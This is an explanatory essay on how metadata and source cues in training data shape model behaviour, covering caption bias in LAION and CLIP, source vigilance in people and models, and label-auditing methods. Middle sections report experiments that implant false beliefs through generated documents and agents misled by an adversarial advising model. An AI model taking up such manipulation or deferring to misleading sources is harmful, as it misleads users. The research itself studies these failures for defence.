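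Girrbach and colleagues used 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", to compare the data with trained models. They repeated the analysis with 356 words from *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024), an audit that found gender and racial stereotypes in four versions of CLIP.

For each word, the team took the images captioned with it that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They then measured whether a trained CLIP model placed the word closer to pictures of women or of men, and fitted a straight line between the two measures. For the social roles, the line accounted for 57 to 71% of the variation in one CLIP model's gender bias, depending on the test pictures. The fit was best with pictures from LAION-400M itself. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models.

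For two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the line accounted for 64% and 63% of the variation in how often their pictures showed women. Both had trained on parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B, which the team expected to have similar content.

The 60 to 70% figures describe differences between words, so they don't show that balanced captions would remove that share of the bias. The line would fit just as well if a model doubled every imbalance in the data, or shifted every word towards men by the same amount. The team's results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white.

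### What happened as the collections grew

Earlier audits had less information about who was in the pictures. In 2021, *Multimodal datasets* searched LAION-400M's captions for everyday words. A sexual term appeared in the caption or web address for 28% of the 37,769 captions containing "Latina" and 34% of those containing "Desi", a word for people and things from South Asia. The list of sexual terms included "hot" and "adult", so some matches were probably innocent. Even so, LAION's own tag for unsafe images didn't reliably identify the problem, marking 9,327 of the 11,782 "Desi" matches as unlikely to be unsafe.

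Two years later, *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, an English collection more than five times as large. A hate-speech detector, run on samples of 3.2 million and 12.8 million captions, flagged 0.298% of the captions from the smaller collection and 0.344% from the larger one as hateful, targeted or aggressive. That is a relative increase of about 15%, although both rates are close to three in a thousand. The detector also makes mistakes. For example, it gave a caption urging a man to burn his trousers an aggression score above the cut-off.

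The increase may not be due to size, because LAION had also lowered the minimum similarity score between caption and image for inclusion from 0.3 to 0.28. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible cause. A later version of the audit, *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), reports inoffensive pictures with extremely toxic captions, which a filter that examines only the image would miss.

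The 2023 audit also tested models trained on the two collections. The test used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt. The models matched each portrait to "human being" or one of seven degrading descriptions, including "criminal". A large CLIP model trained on LAION-400M matched 14% of the Black men to "criminal". The same architecture trained on LAION-2B-en did so for 77%. For Black women, the rate rose from 21% to 41%.

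Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, tested 14 models and reported that training on the larger collection made "criminal" more likely for Black and Latino men in the large models but less likely in the small ones. The evidence for the large-model result is limited, because it comes from three saved models with the same architecture, two of which are consecutive stages of one training run. Birhane and colleagues say that changing the labels, the sentence template or the architecture could easily reverse the results.

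Models trained on other collections have done better on part of this test. *DataComp* (2023) repeated it with its own models, which put at most 0.1% of faces from any group in a non-human category. Some of those models had trained on pictures with blurred faces, so the results don't isolate the effect of better captions.

LAION withdrew its collections in December 2023, after Stanford researchers reported links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B. It released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. The clean-up focused on links to suspected illegal images, not stereotyped captions. Withdrawing the collections did not affect models already trained on them or copies researchers had downloaded.

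### Captions, pictures or the model

The audits show that the data contain stereotyped associations and that trained models have similar ones. It is harder to show that the captions caused the models' bias. In the hospital example, all 1,000 people were doctors and 350 captions were false. But the same table could come from 1,000 accurate captions if the crawler had found 300 female nurses and only 50 male ones. Correcting captions would help only in the first case.

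Real pictures have similar imbalances. One test that Sarridis and colleagues used has models identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Models typically do worst on blond men, the group with the fewest pictures. Even if every caption is correct, a model could learn to associate blond hair with women.

Girrbach and colleagues had a model write a new description of each person in LAION-400M from the picture alone. Weapons and military topics were still strongly associated with men perceived as Middle Eastern, so part of that association seems to come from the choice of pictures. But crime words were rare in the new descriptions, which suggests that the web captions added much of the crime language. Neither result is conclusive, since the model could reproduce stereotypes of its own or avoid harsh words.

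OpenAI's CLIP, which filtered the pairs for LAION-400M, may also have shaped the data. If CLIP already associated a group with crime, a caption that made the same association could have scored higher and been more likely to get in. The CLIP text encoder that Stable Diffusion uses to process prompts is another possible source of bias. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that Stable Diffusion models with this encoder learned biased first impressions of faces like CLIP's. A strong correlation with LAION's captions therefore can't show which part of the system introduced a stereotype.

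The model's design also matters. Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size on a test of cars against misleading backgrounds. The larger models averaged 4.2 percentage points lower on the worst-performing group, but the results varied widely, and the larger model did better in 12 of the 26 comparisons.

The same study provides evidence that data have an effect of their own. In seven sets of comparisons, the models differed only in their training data. Larger and more carefully selected collections tended to give better results on the worst-performing groups. This conflicts with any simple claim that larger collections make bias worse, although the tests covered cars and hair colour, not insulting descriptions of people. The comparisons also changed the pictures and captions together, so they can't separate their effects.

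A direct test would be to train the same model twice on the same pictures, once with the original captions and once with the stereotyped wording corrected. None of these studies did this, and it would be expensive because it means training a model like CLIP from scratch. In the hospital example, the corrected captions would use "doctor" for all 1,000 photographs. If the second model still placed women closer to "nurse", the remaining association would have to come from something other than those captions.

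## How people treat the same information

A sensible person would probably have avoided the mistakes in these examples, because they would know who attached a piece of information and why, which the training data leave out. A photographer puts a copyright mark on a picture to claim ownership, which has nothing to do with whether the picture shows a horse. Someone who knows this discounts the mark when deciding what is in the picture, however often marks and horses have appeared together.

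In the forum example, the "Verified" tag is nine times as common on acceptable answers as on unacceptable ones, so seeing it should multiply the odds that an answer is acceptable by nine. Suppose someone learns that the moderators tag their friends, who happen to write well. If the moderators later make friends who write no better than anyone else, the right multiplier for new answers is one. A person can discount the tag this way after hearing a sentence of explanation.

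Using such a cue is sometimes reasonable, and patient numbers helped win the breast cancer competition. But a person who knows where a cue comes from can tell when to stop using it.

### Vigilance in adults and children

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) gave that name to the ability to judge what others say. They argue that people depend on others for most of what they know, although speakers can be mistaken or dishonest. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile, so communication can last only if listeners can filter claims. They distinguish vigilance towards the source (who is speaking) from vigilance towards the content (whether the claim is consistent). Pradhan and Goley (2026) later applied this distinction to language models in *Trust, but Don't Verify*.

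People start to judge sources early in childhood. In *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) had three- and four-year-olds watch two people name familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. The two people then gave different made-up names for an object the children didn't know. The children tended to accept the name from the person who had been right before.

*Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007) varied how accurate the two people were. The more accurate person was right 100% or 75% of the time, and the less accurate one 25% or 0%. Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate person in every combination. Three-year-olds did so only when that person had made no mistakes, which suggests they avoided anyone who had been wrong instead of comparing how often each person was right.

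A track record is only a correlation between a person and correct answers, so a model could learn it too. An experiment by Einav and Robinson (2011) is closer to the case of the moderators who tag their friends. According to Guan's summary in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), children distinguished people who had been right on their own from people who had been right with help, so they were responding to how the record came about as well as to the record itself. Guan also cites evidence that children don't freely extend trust in an expert to other subjects, although they do extend distrust of someone incompetent.

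### When people fail to discount

Adults often keep using a claim after learning that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) gave participants a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later correction said that the closet was empty. Participants who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire, though less so when the correction also supplied another cause. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) found that warning participants about the effect in advance reduced it but did not eliminate it (*Explicit Warnings Reduce But Do Not Eliminate the Continued Influence of Misinformation in Memory*).

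People can also remember a claim but stop connecting it to its source. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave participants identical articles attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. At first, the trustworthy sources changed more opinions. Four weeks later this advantage was gone, partly because opinions had moved towards the articles from untrustworthy sources. Kelman and Hovland (1953) found that reminding people of the source brought the difference back, so they had not simply forgotten who made the claim. Later researchers often failed to reproduce the delayed rise in persuasion, and a review by Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) found that the rise was stronger when people learned about the source after reading the message.

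In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) presented statements about the meanings of unfamiliar words and labelled each one true or false. When a second task interrupted participants just after the label appeared, they became more likely to remember false statements as true, but no more likely to remember true statements as false. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people accept a claim as they understand it and need further effort to reject it. Sperber and colleagues dispute this, pointing out that the statements in such experiments were irrelevant to the participants, who had little reason to be vigilant.

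These are mostly failures of memory. People who judge a source well when they hear a claim can still use the claim later as if they had never judged the source.

### Teaching a model which tag to rely on

A model, too, can take account of a source either during training or while answering a question. Training on a document changes the model's parameters, but the model no longer has the text when someone asks a question later. If the document is in the prompt instead, the model has the text while it answers, and its parameters stay the same. Findings about one case may therefore not hold for the other.

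In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia, an openly available language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions about 4,000 famous people. In most of the questions, they replaced people's names with random strings, or aliases. Separate training examples, called definitions, linked aliases to names. Each definition had a random six-character tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra".

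In the first stage of fine-tuning, the model trained on definitions and on questions with answers. Definitions with one tag were always correct, and those with the other tag were always wrong. For example, a correct definition might link xyz to Cleopatra, and the answer to "What did xyz do?" would be "Queen". A wrong definition might link abc to Socrates, while the answers about abc described someone else. Each tag covered about 1,000 people. The definitions and questions were separate examples, so the model could learn how reliable each tag was only by connecting information across documents.

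The second stage used new people and new aliases, with definitions but no questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then tested the model on questions about these people. This time the definitions were correct whichever tag they had, but the model answered more accurately when the definition had the previously reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant". The gap was larger when they asked whose name an alias stood for, although accuracy on that test was lower.

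The second stage did not reward the model for treating the tags differently, and the model learned to predict both sets of definitions about equally well. But the first stage had changed how much the model used a definition when answering questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, meaning that ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later examples.

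One possible explanation is that a training step on a definition also slightly changes the model's answers about that alias. After the first stage, steps on definitions with the reliable tag were more closely aligned with the direction that would improve those answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this alignment but couldn't establish its cause. The difference between tags also shrank as they processed more examples in each step, and nearly vanished when each step used almost the whole data set. But the model's accuracy also fell, which makes that result hard to interpret.

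The effect depended on how well the tags predicted whether a definition was correct. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied α, the share of people with a "reliable" tag whose definitions were correct and, equally, the share with an "unreliable" tag whose definitions were wrong. At α = 0.5 the tags carried no information, and the model treated them alike. The difference grew as α rose. At α = 0.95, the model absorbed wrong definitions tagged "reliable" more than correct definitions tagged "unreliable", even though the training questions contradicted the wrong definitions and supported the correct ones. The same learning that resembles vigilance can therefore lead a model to follow a tag against better evidence, much as Jia and Wu's models followed a reward note.

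A third tag, absent from the first stage, complicates the comparison with trust. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with this unfamiliar tag than on those with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. When they combined the two stages, the model did better with the reliable tag. The effect first became noticeable in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and also appeared in Llama 2 with 7 billion, but all the data were artificial.

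### Documents from credible institutions

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used much more realistic documents in *Believe It or Not* and found no strong effect of source credibility. In their main experiments, they trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 40,000 generated documents that supported a false claim, such as that cakes are usually baked at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They also included 40,000 ordinary web pages in the training data to keep the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. They then measured "belief", meaning how consistent the model's answers and internal activity were with the claim being true.

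One experiment tested whether the credibility of training documents affects how often models agree with a false claim in them. Another model, Claude, rewrote the documents in several ways. One version attributed claims to well-known people and institutions, one to believable invented ones, and one to nobody in particular. The choice of source made no difference to how often the trained models agreed with the false claim. A fourth version replaced technical language with everyday language, which somewhat reduced agreement on some tests. Lower credibility may not explain this drop, because the rewriting also made the documents more generic, and the test with the clearest drop itself used highly technical text.

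The forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that training models on invented stories about well-behaved AI may make them distrust their developers. It cites Krasheninnikov and colleagues as evidence that models learn to recognise document quality. A commenter replied that this evidence was slightly out of date, because Slocum and colleagues had found little or no effect of source reliability. The post's author responded mainly by pointing to differences in scale. Training on such stories had used 11 billion tokens, compared with 20 million in Slocum and colleagues' experiments and probably about 2 million in Krasheninnikov and colleagues'.

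Scale may matter, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues removed the effect at the same scale by making the tags uninformative. This points to a difference that forum commenters missed. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, every version of the documents supported the same false claim, and nothing else in the fine-tuning data showed that one kind of source was right more often than another. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), a study of how models combine facts from separate training documents, similarly describes the earlier effect as arising when other training examples agree with the reliable source and contradict the unreliable one.

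The studies are therefore compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues show that a model can learn to favour a source whose claims hold up elsewhere in the data, while Slocum and colleagues show that adding respectable names to documents doesn't have this effect by itself. The second result is evidence against the stronger idea that pretraining had already taught the model to absorb much more from documents that mention well-known institutions. This evidence is tentative because the model was trained on 40,000 documents, and false claims typically took hold with between 2,000 and 10,000. Agreement with the more plausible claims may therefore have been too high for a modest effect of credibility to show.

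Explicit labels can fail as well. The Ars Technica article *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* describes experiments in which models were trained on documents that repeatedly denied the false claims they contained, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal in the 100 metres. The models still treated such claims as true, even when the documents were presented as fiction or as coming from a debunked conspiracy website. Adding specific corrections, such as the name of the real winner, reduced the average rate of belief across six claims to 39.9%.

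Krasheninnikov and colleagues had seen a milder version of this problem. When they used "is" and "is not" as the tags and skipped the first stage, the model absorbed the "is" statements better on direct questions about names, but not on questions about the people's lives. The problem closely resembles the one in the warehouse fire experiment, although the causes may differ. Johnson and Seifert's participants could often recall the correction, but the article's figures don't show whether the models could reproduce the warnings.

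Fiction in ordinary training data may be less of a problem because other documents usually discuss it as fiction. In a forum discussion of *Negation neglect*, a commenter asked what would happen if a novel in which Sheeran wins a medal were widely reproduced and nobody ever wrote that he hadn't won one. A person who read the novel would still know from the cover that it was a novel. Models have fewer chances to compare a text with other sources. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy in language models, notes that they often don't process several documents together during training, let alone several on one subject.

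### Reading a source in a prompt

Models use a source's record better when it is in the prompt. Guan gave six models an experiment similar to the ones with preschoolers. The prompt contained a 20-week log of two villagers' forecasts of a river's level. One villager was right in 18 weeks and the other in 10. All six models gave a new forecast more credence when it came from the more accurate villager, by between 15.5 and 41.1 points on a 100-point scale. Five also gave that villager more credence on claims about hidden natural causes, such as whether conditions in the goat pens had caused a fever, by 18.2 to 30.3 points, but hardly any more on claims about spirits.

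Models also respond to a source's stated track record. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models followed a source's wrong answer more often as the source's stated accuracy increased, and that a credible outside source influenced them more than the user's own opinion did. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), raising the stated reliability of a misleading source from 20% to 90% increased the rate at which Gemma followed it from 1.3% to 58.6%, and the rate for Claude from 2.6% to 20.3%. The change had little effect on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B.

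The source an answer is attributed to seems to matter more than how the attribution is presented. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, models gave particular weight to an answer that appeared as a lookup tool's official output, but most changed their answers nearly as much when a user merely reported that the tool had given that answer.

Responding to reliability in the right direction doesn't mean responding by the right amount. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared models with an exact standard. Suppose a question has four options, and a source picks the correct one with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. By the same reasoning as for the five-option notes, its choice should change the log-odds of the option it picks by

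Δ = log(3r / (1 − r)).

At r = 25% the source is guessing, so Δ is zero and a reader should ignore the source. Below 25%, Δ is negative. At r = 0 the source's choice is always wrong, so a reader can rule it out.

Guo and colleagues tested small versions of Qwen and Gemma, with roughly 2 billion parameters, sampling hundreds of answers to each question. Both models became more likely to choose the option a source suggested, even when the prompt said that the source was right 25% or 0% of the time. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds of choosing that option by about 360 (an increase of 5.89 in log-odds). It multiplied them by about 4.3 in Qwen (1.46) and 1.5 in Gemma (0.40).

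The models could lower an option's odds when the prompt was more direct. When a professor said the answer was *not* a particular option, that option's log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. The models were worse at recognizing what a poor record implied. Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the log-odds by about 0.44, enough to take an option from 20% to 28%. A hint from the user's dog raised them by at least 2, enough to take the same option to about 65%.

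Training may contribute to this. Guo and colleagues rewarded a small artificial model equally for following hints from an informative source and from an uninformative one, and it learned to follow both. They don't claim that Qwen and Gemma acquired the habit this way, and the results may not hold for much larger models.

### Noticing a flaw and acting on it

Larger models can fail in a different way. Pradhan and Goley gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's customer retention rate. One source sometimes supported its figure with impossible statistics. In one version, it cited a survey of 2,400 customers with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. At a retention rate of 75%, the interval should be about 3.5 points wide.

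When Pradhan and Goley showed models the claim alone and asked for a statistical review, the models identified this flaw in 95 to 100% of cases, but they identified an impossible p-value in at most 23%. The models also criticised every valid claim, so identifying the specific flaw is better evidence of detection than criticism alone.

In the conversation, the models mostly failed to act on the flaw. Pradhan and Goley measured a source's influence as

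(ŷ − c) / (a − c),

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the source's figure and c is the average of the other sources that took a position. A value of 0 means the model followed the others, and 1 means it followed the source. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones did. Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 29.4% of its reasoning traces, more often than any other model whose reasoning they could examine, but still endorsed the source in 48% of those cases.

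Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist of the exact statistical checks to make. The table shows the source's influence when no other source agreed with it.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible, with checklist | Valid, with checklist |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
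| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

With the checklist, Opus and Sonnet became more sceptical of valid statistics, but the gap between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus. The researchers conclude that the checklist made models sceptical of everything instead of helping them discriminate, which seems too strong given the wider gap. The checklist is still not a practical defence, because whoever writes it has to know the flaw in advance.

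Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found a similar gap in agents, which are models that carry out tasks over several steps. The agents had to find a safe download, choose a genuine bargain among online listings, or select a secure code change. Without advice, they succeeded about 71% of the time on average. Advice from a second model instructed to mislead them lowered this rate by 40.6 percentage points. But when the researchers asked the agents to rate the advised actions, the average rating was negative for harmful advice and positive for helpful advice. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 24 tasks, but the agents plainly had some ability to judge advice and didn't use that ability when acting.

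### How far the contrast holds

Careful readers would do better than these models in some cases. Anyone who understands that a source is always wrong can rule out its answer. But people also respond to signs of authority that reveal little about the content. Guan reports data from 301 participants in an international study who rated the credibility of obscure, meaningless statements on a seven-point scale. The statements averaged 4.34 when attributed to a scientist and 3.69 when attributed to a spiritual leader. Pradhan and Goley cite research in which non-experts thought studies were better when they included meaningless equations. Someone skimming a workplace conversation might overlook an impossible confidence interval too, but Pradhan and Goley's experiment had no human participants for comparison.

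People and models therefore differ least in how they treat information in a prompt, where models use sources' track records and people are often careless. They differ more in how they learn. A person can ask why a tag exists and apply the answer to examples they have already seen, although the old claims may still influence them. Ordinary training has no such step. Models can learn to absorb less from an unreliable source, but the clearest evidence of this is a small effect in artificial data where other examples exposed the source's errors.

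This comparison is incomplete because nobody gave people Jia and Wu's training questions. People would probably also learn to use the reward note, which would be reasonable as long as the note was right. Their responses would be most informative once the note moved to an answer they knew was wrong. Many would presumably stop following it, especially if they knew who had put it there, but given the experiments on continued influence, we shouldn't assume that all of them would.

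## Checking whether metadata is true

Before training, developers can check whether metadata is true by sampling records from each source and comparing each field with the content or, where the content can't settle the question, with an independent record. They use the mistakes they find to estimate an error rate, with an uncertainty interval, for each field and source. They can then decide which fields to leave alone and which need automatic checks across the whole collection. Comparing records this way can reveal false metadata, but it doesn't detect true metadata that is still a harmful cue.

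### Language tags, one language at a time

An audit of language tags clearly shows the reason for sampling each source separately. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) examined five public collections of web text in many languages, divided into 205 parts by language or language pair. A volunteer read up to 100 random lines from each part and marked those that were in the wrong language, were not language at all, or were bad translations. The volunteers found no correct lines in 15 parts, and fewer than half the lines were usable in 87.

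A single sample from a whole collection would have missed most of these errors. In mC4, one of the five collections, 16.0% of lines were in the wrong language when all languages were weighted equally, but only 2.3% when they were weighted by size. Eight large languages make up over 63% of mC4, and their text is nearly perfect. Much of the text tagged as Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, is really Kinyarwanda, and much of the "Hawaiian" is Twi, which is spoken in Ghana. The classifier that assigned the tags did not support Kinyarwanda or Twi, so it labeled the text as languages it did support.

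In a sixth collection, JW300, 48 of the 417 language codes are for sign languages, but the text under those codes is mostly English or Spanish. The web pages likely contained videos with sign-language interpreters, and the tags probably described the videos instead of the text.

Kreutzer and colleagues concentrated on the smallest languages and asked volunteers to be lenient, so their figures aren't error rates for the collections as a whole. But their work shows that such an audit takes little effort. Reading 100 lines took between two minutes and two hours, and people who didn't speak a language could often do it. When judging only whether a line was acceptable, non-speakers agreed with speakers on 79% of lines from one collection of translations.

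Automatic filters did less well. On the parts where under half the lines were correct, a stronger language classifier raised the median share of correct text from 13.8% to 43.9%, but recall fell by 77.5%. Filtering raised the correct share of the Lingala part from 8% to 80% but removed half its good sentences. These results are for tools from 2021. *CommonLID* (2026) re-evaluates language classifiers on web text, and *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) uses an AI agent to audit the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a multilingual counterpart to FineWeb.

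### Licences

A reader can check a language tag by looking at the text, but the text rarely shows which licence covers it. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) therefore traced the origins of 1,858 data sets from 44 widely used collections of fine-tuning data, and recorded each data set's identity, characteristics, sources and licence. Legal and AI experts guided the work, and software helped with some of the annotation.

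Auditors need to trace licences because data sets are often built from other data sets. Suppose a data set's original authors forbid commercial use, and someone later includes it in a bundle with a permissive licence. The bundle's licence field is then wrong for that data set, but an auditor can't tell this from the bundle alone. A missing licence is easier to notice but no easier to fill in. In both cases, the auditor has to find the original release and read its terms. Two websites that list the same licence don't confirm it if both copied it from the same bundle.

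### What a sample can establish

The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval measures the uncertainty in an error rate estimated from a sample. For a 95% interval, the lower limit is the error rate in the full dataset at which a sample of the same size would have a 2.5% chance of containing at least as many errors as the reviewer found. The upper limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of containing that many errors or fewer.

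| Errors in the sample | Estimated error rate | 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0–3.6% |
| 2 of 100 | 2% | 0.2–7.0% |
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 4.9–17.6% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 8.2–12.0% |

Suppose a developer can tolerate an error rate of 5%. If 100 records contain no errors, the field can stay as it is. If 1,000 records contain 100 errors, the field needs an automatic check, a better source or removal. The two middle rows are inconclusive, so the developer should read more records. The right tolerance depends on how training uses the field. An error rate of a few percent might do little harm if the field is used as a sampling weight, but be serious if it is used as a training target.

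*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of interval to audit four data sets whose labels indicate whether one text is consistent with another. Error rates in samples of 160 items each ranged from 6.2% to 21.2%. The lower limits for the error rates in the full data sets ranged from 3.0% to 15.8%.

These intervals account for sampling error but not for mistakes by the reviewers. When two of the researchers independently reread disputed items, they agreed on only 75.7% of them before discussion and 93.2% afterwards. Fields that require judgement should therefore have two reviewers.

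### Confident learning

A sample shows roughly how many records are wrong, but developers also need to find the wrong ones among the millions nobody has read. Confident learning does this by comparing the given labels with a classifier's predictions. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) built the method from several earlier ideas and released it as free software.

The developer first trains a classifier to predict the label from the content. The predictions have to be out-of-sample, meaning each comes from a model that did not train on that record. Otherwise, the model might have memorised a wrong label. Northcutt and colleagues usually split the data into four parts, trained on three and predicted the labels of the fourth, then rotated the parts until every record had a prediction.

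The next step is to set a threshold for each label. The threshold for label j is the average probability that the classifier gives j on the Nⱼ records that already have that label:

tⱼ = (1/Nⱼ) Σ P(j | xᵢ).

Separate thresholds are useful because classifiers are often more confident about some labels than others. A record counts as "likely j" if its probability for j is at least tⱼ. If it passes the thresholds for several labels, the method uses the most probable of those labels. If it passes none, the method leaves it out of the count.

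In a sample of 100 pages tagged "news" and 100 tagged "advertising", the threshold might be 0.7 for news and 0.8 for advertising. A page tagged "news" with a probability of 0.85 for advertising counts as likely advertising. A page with 0.75 for advertising and 0.25 for news meets neither threshold, so it isn't counted, even though advertising is the more probable label. The full count might be as follows:

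| Given tag | Likely news | Likely advertising | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| News | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Advertising | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The suspect tags are those on the 15 likely advertisements tagged "news" and the 5 likely news pages tagged "advertising". Together these are 20 of the 200 pages, so about 10% of the tags may be wrong. Advertisements seem to be mistagged more often than news pages. About 14% of the likely advertisements (15 of 110) have the tag "news", while only 6% of the likely news pages (5 of 90) have the tag "advertising". When some records pass no threshold and are left out of the count, the method scales each row up to its full total. If only 80 of the 100 pages tagged "news" had been counted, 12 of them as likely advertisements, the estimate would still be 15 in 100.

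Precision and recall measure how well such a check works. Precision is the share of flagged records that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong records that the check flags. Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, after deliberately changing 20% or 40% of the labels. The standard version had a precision of 67 to 78% and a recall of 84 to 91%.

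Real errors are harder to detect. The team examined 500 of the pictures that the method flagged in ImageNet and found a genuine problem with 58% of them. That figure includes pictures showing more than one object and overlapping categories, such as two categories both called "maillot", so the share with a plainly wrong label was lower. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the errors flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match well with the errors people recognise.

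False alarms tend to be correctly labeled records that the classifier misclassifies. In a test on Amazon reviews, some of these were sarcastic. One reviewer gave an album one star and wrote, "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b." The classifier, which only averaged information about words and short phrases, predicted five stars.

### When the checker learns the same mistake

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a record's true category. Biased metadata breaks this assumption because records in the same category have different error rates depending on, say, the writer's dialect. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds the errors exactly if the assumption holds, each label is more common among records that belong to its category than among records from any other category, and the classifier's predictions meet some further conditions.

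If every advertisement from one shopping site is tagged "news", a random four-way split will leave many of those mislabeled advertisements in the training parts. The classifier then learns that such pages are news, so its out-of-sample predictions agree with the tags and the table shows nothing suspicious. The "Hawaiian" text in mC4 would be difficult for the same reason. A classifier trained on mC4's tags would learn to label Twi as Hawaiian, and it couldn't predict "Twi" because no record has that label.

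Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, found this failure in Clothing1M, a dataset of clothing images. One category had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most of the detection methods they tested did no better there than picking images at random.

Errors that go undetected are often more harmful than the ones that are caught, because systematic errors push results in one direction instead of just adding noise, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains.

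A developer can improve the odds of catching wrong tags by splitting the data by website instead of at random. If the shopping site's pages are all held out, the classifier has to label them using what it learned from other sites, and its predictions may disagree with the tags. This won't help if every site's tags have the same error. The developer then needs labels from another source, such as a few thousand records that people have verified.

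### Examples that a model learns late

Other checks are based on how a classifier's predictions change during training. A classifier usually learns common patterns in its first passes over the data and memorises exceptions later. A wrong label is often an exception, so the classifier may take a long time to predict it, or may keep switching between that label and another.

Pickler and colleagues compared several ways of measuring this. One records how soon the classifier first predicts the given label. Another counts the passes on which it predicts something else. The most dependable averages the classifier's probabilities over all passes, then computes

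score = log p̄(best other label) − log p̄(given label).

If the given label has an average probability of 0.2 and the best alternative has an average of 0.6, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A positive score means another label was more probable on average, and the records with the highest scores are the most suspicious.

To compare the methods fairly, the team had each one flag exactly as many items as there were wrong labels, which makes precision and recall equal. For instance, if there are 200 wrong labels and 150 of the 200 flagged items are mislabelled, both measures are 75%. The table gives this figure for data with real labelling errors. CIFAR-10N is CIFAR-10 with two sets of human labels, one made more carefully than the other. The last column shows a version of confident learning that uses the table of given and likely labels to decide how many items to flag in each category.

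| Data | Wrong labels | Averaged probabilities | Count of disagreements | First correct prediction | Confident learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10N, better labels | 9.0% | 76.6% | 76.2% | 52.9% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10N, worse labels | 40.2% | 87.4% | 87.2% | 70.0% | 83.5% |
| Clothing1M | 38.3% | 71.6% | 70.4% | 55.1% | 61.6% |
| Food-101N | 18.5% | 64.9% | 66.6% | 57.2% | 55.3% |

Here a "correct prediction" is one that matches the given label. That measure does worst on most of the data sets because a classifier's predictions fluctuate and can match a wrong label once by luck. Averaging is less sensitive to this, and it needs only one training run instead of one for each part of the data. It did even better on artificial errors, with 93 to 94% on CIFAR-10 when 20% of the labels were wrong.

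These are among the best recent figures for methods that use no outside model, but between an eighth and a third of real errors still remain. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they assume a developer flags exactly as many labels as are wrong, and developers don't normally know that number. The benchmark covered pictures and tables of numbers, not text. Applying the method to web pages would mean training a separate classifier over several passes through the data, because large language models may not go through most of their pretraining documents that many times.

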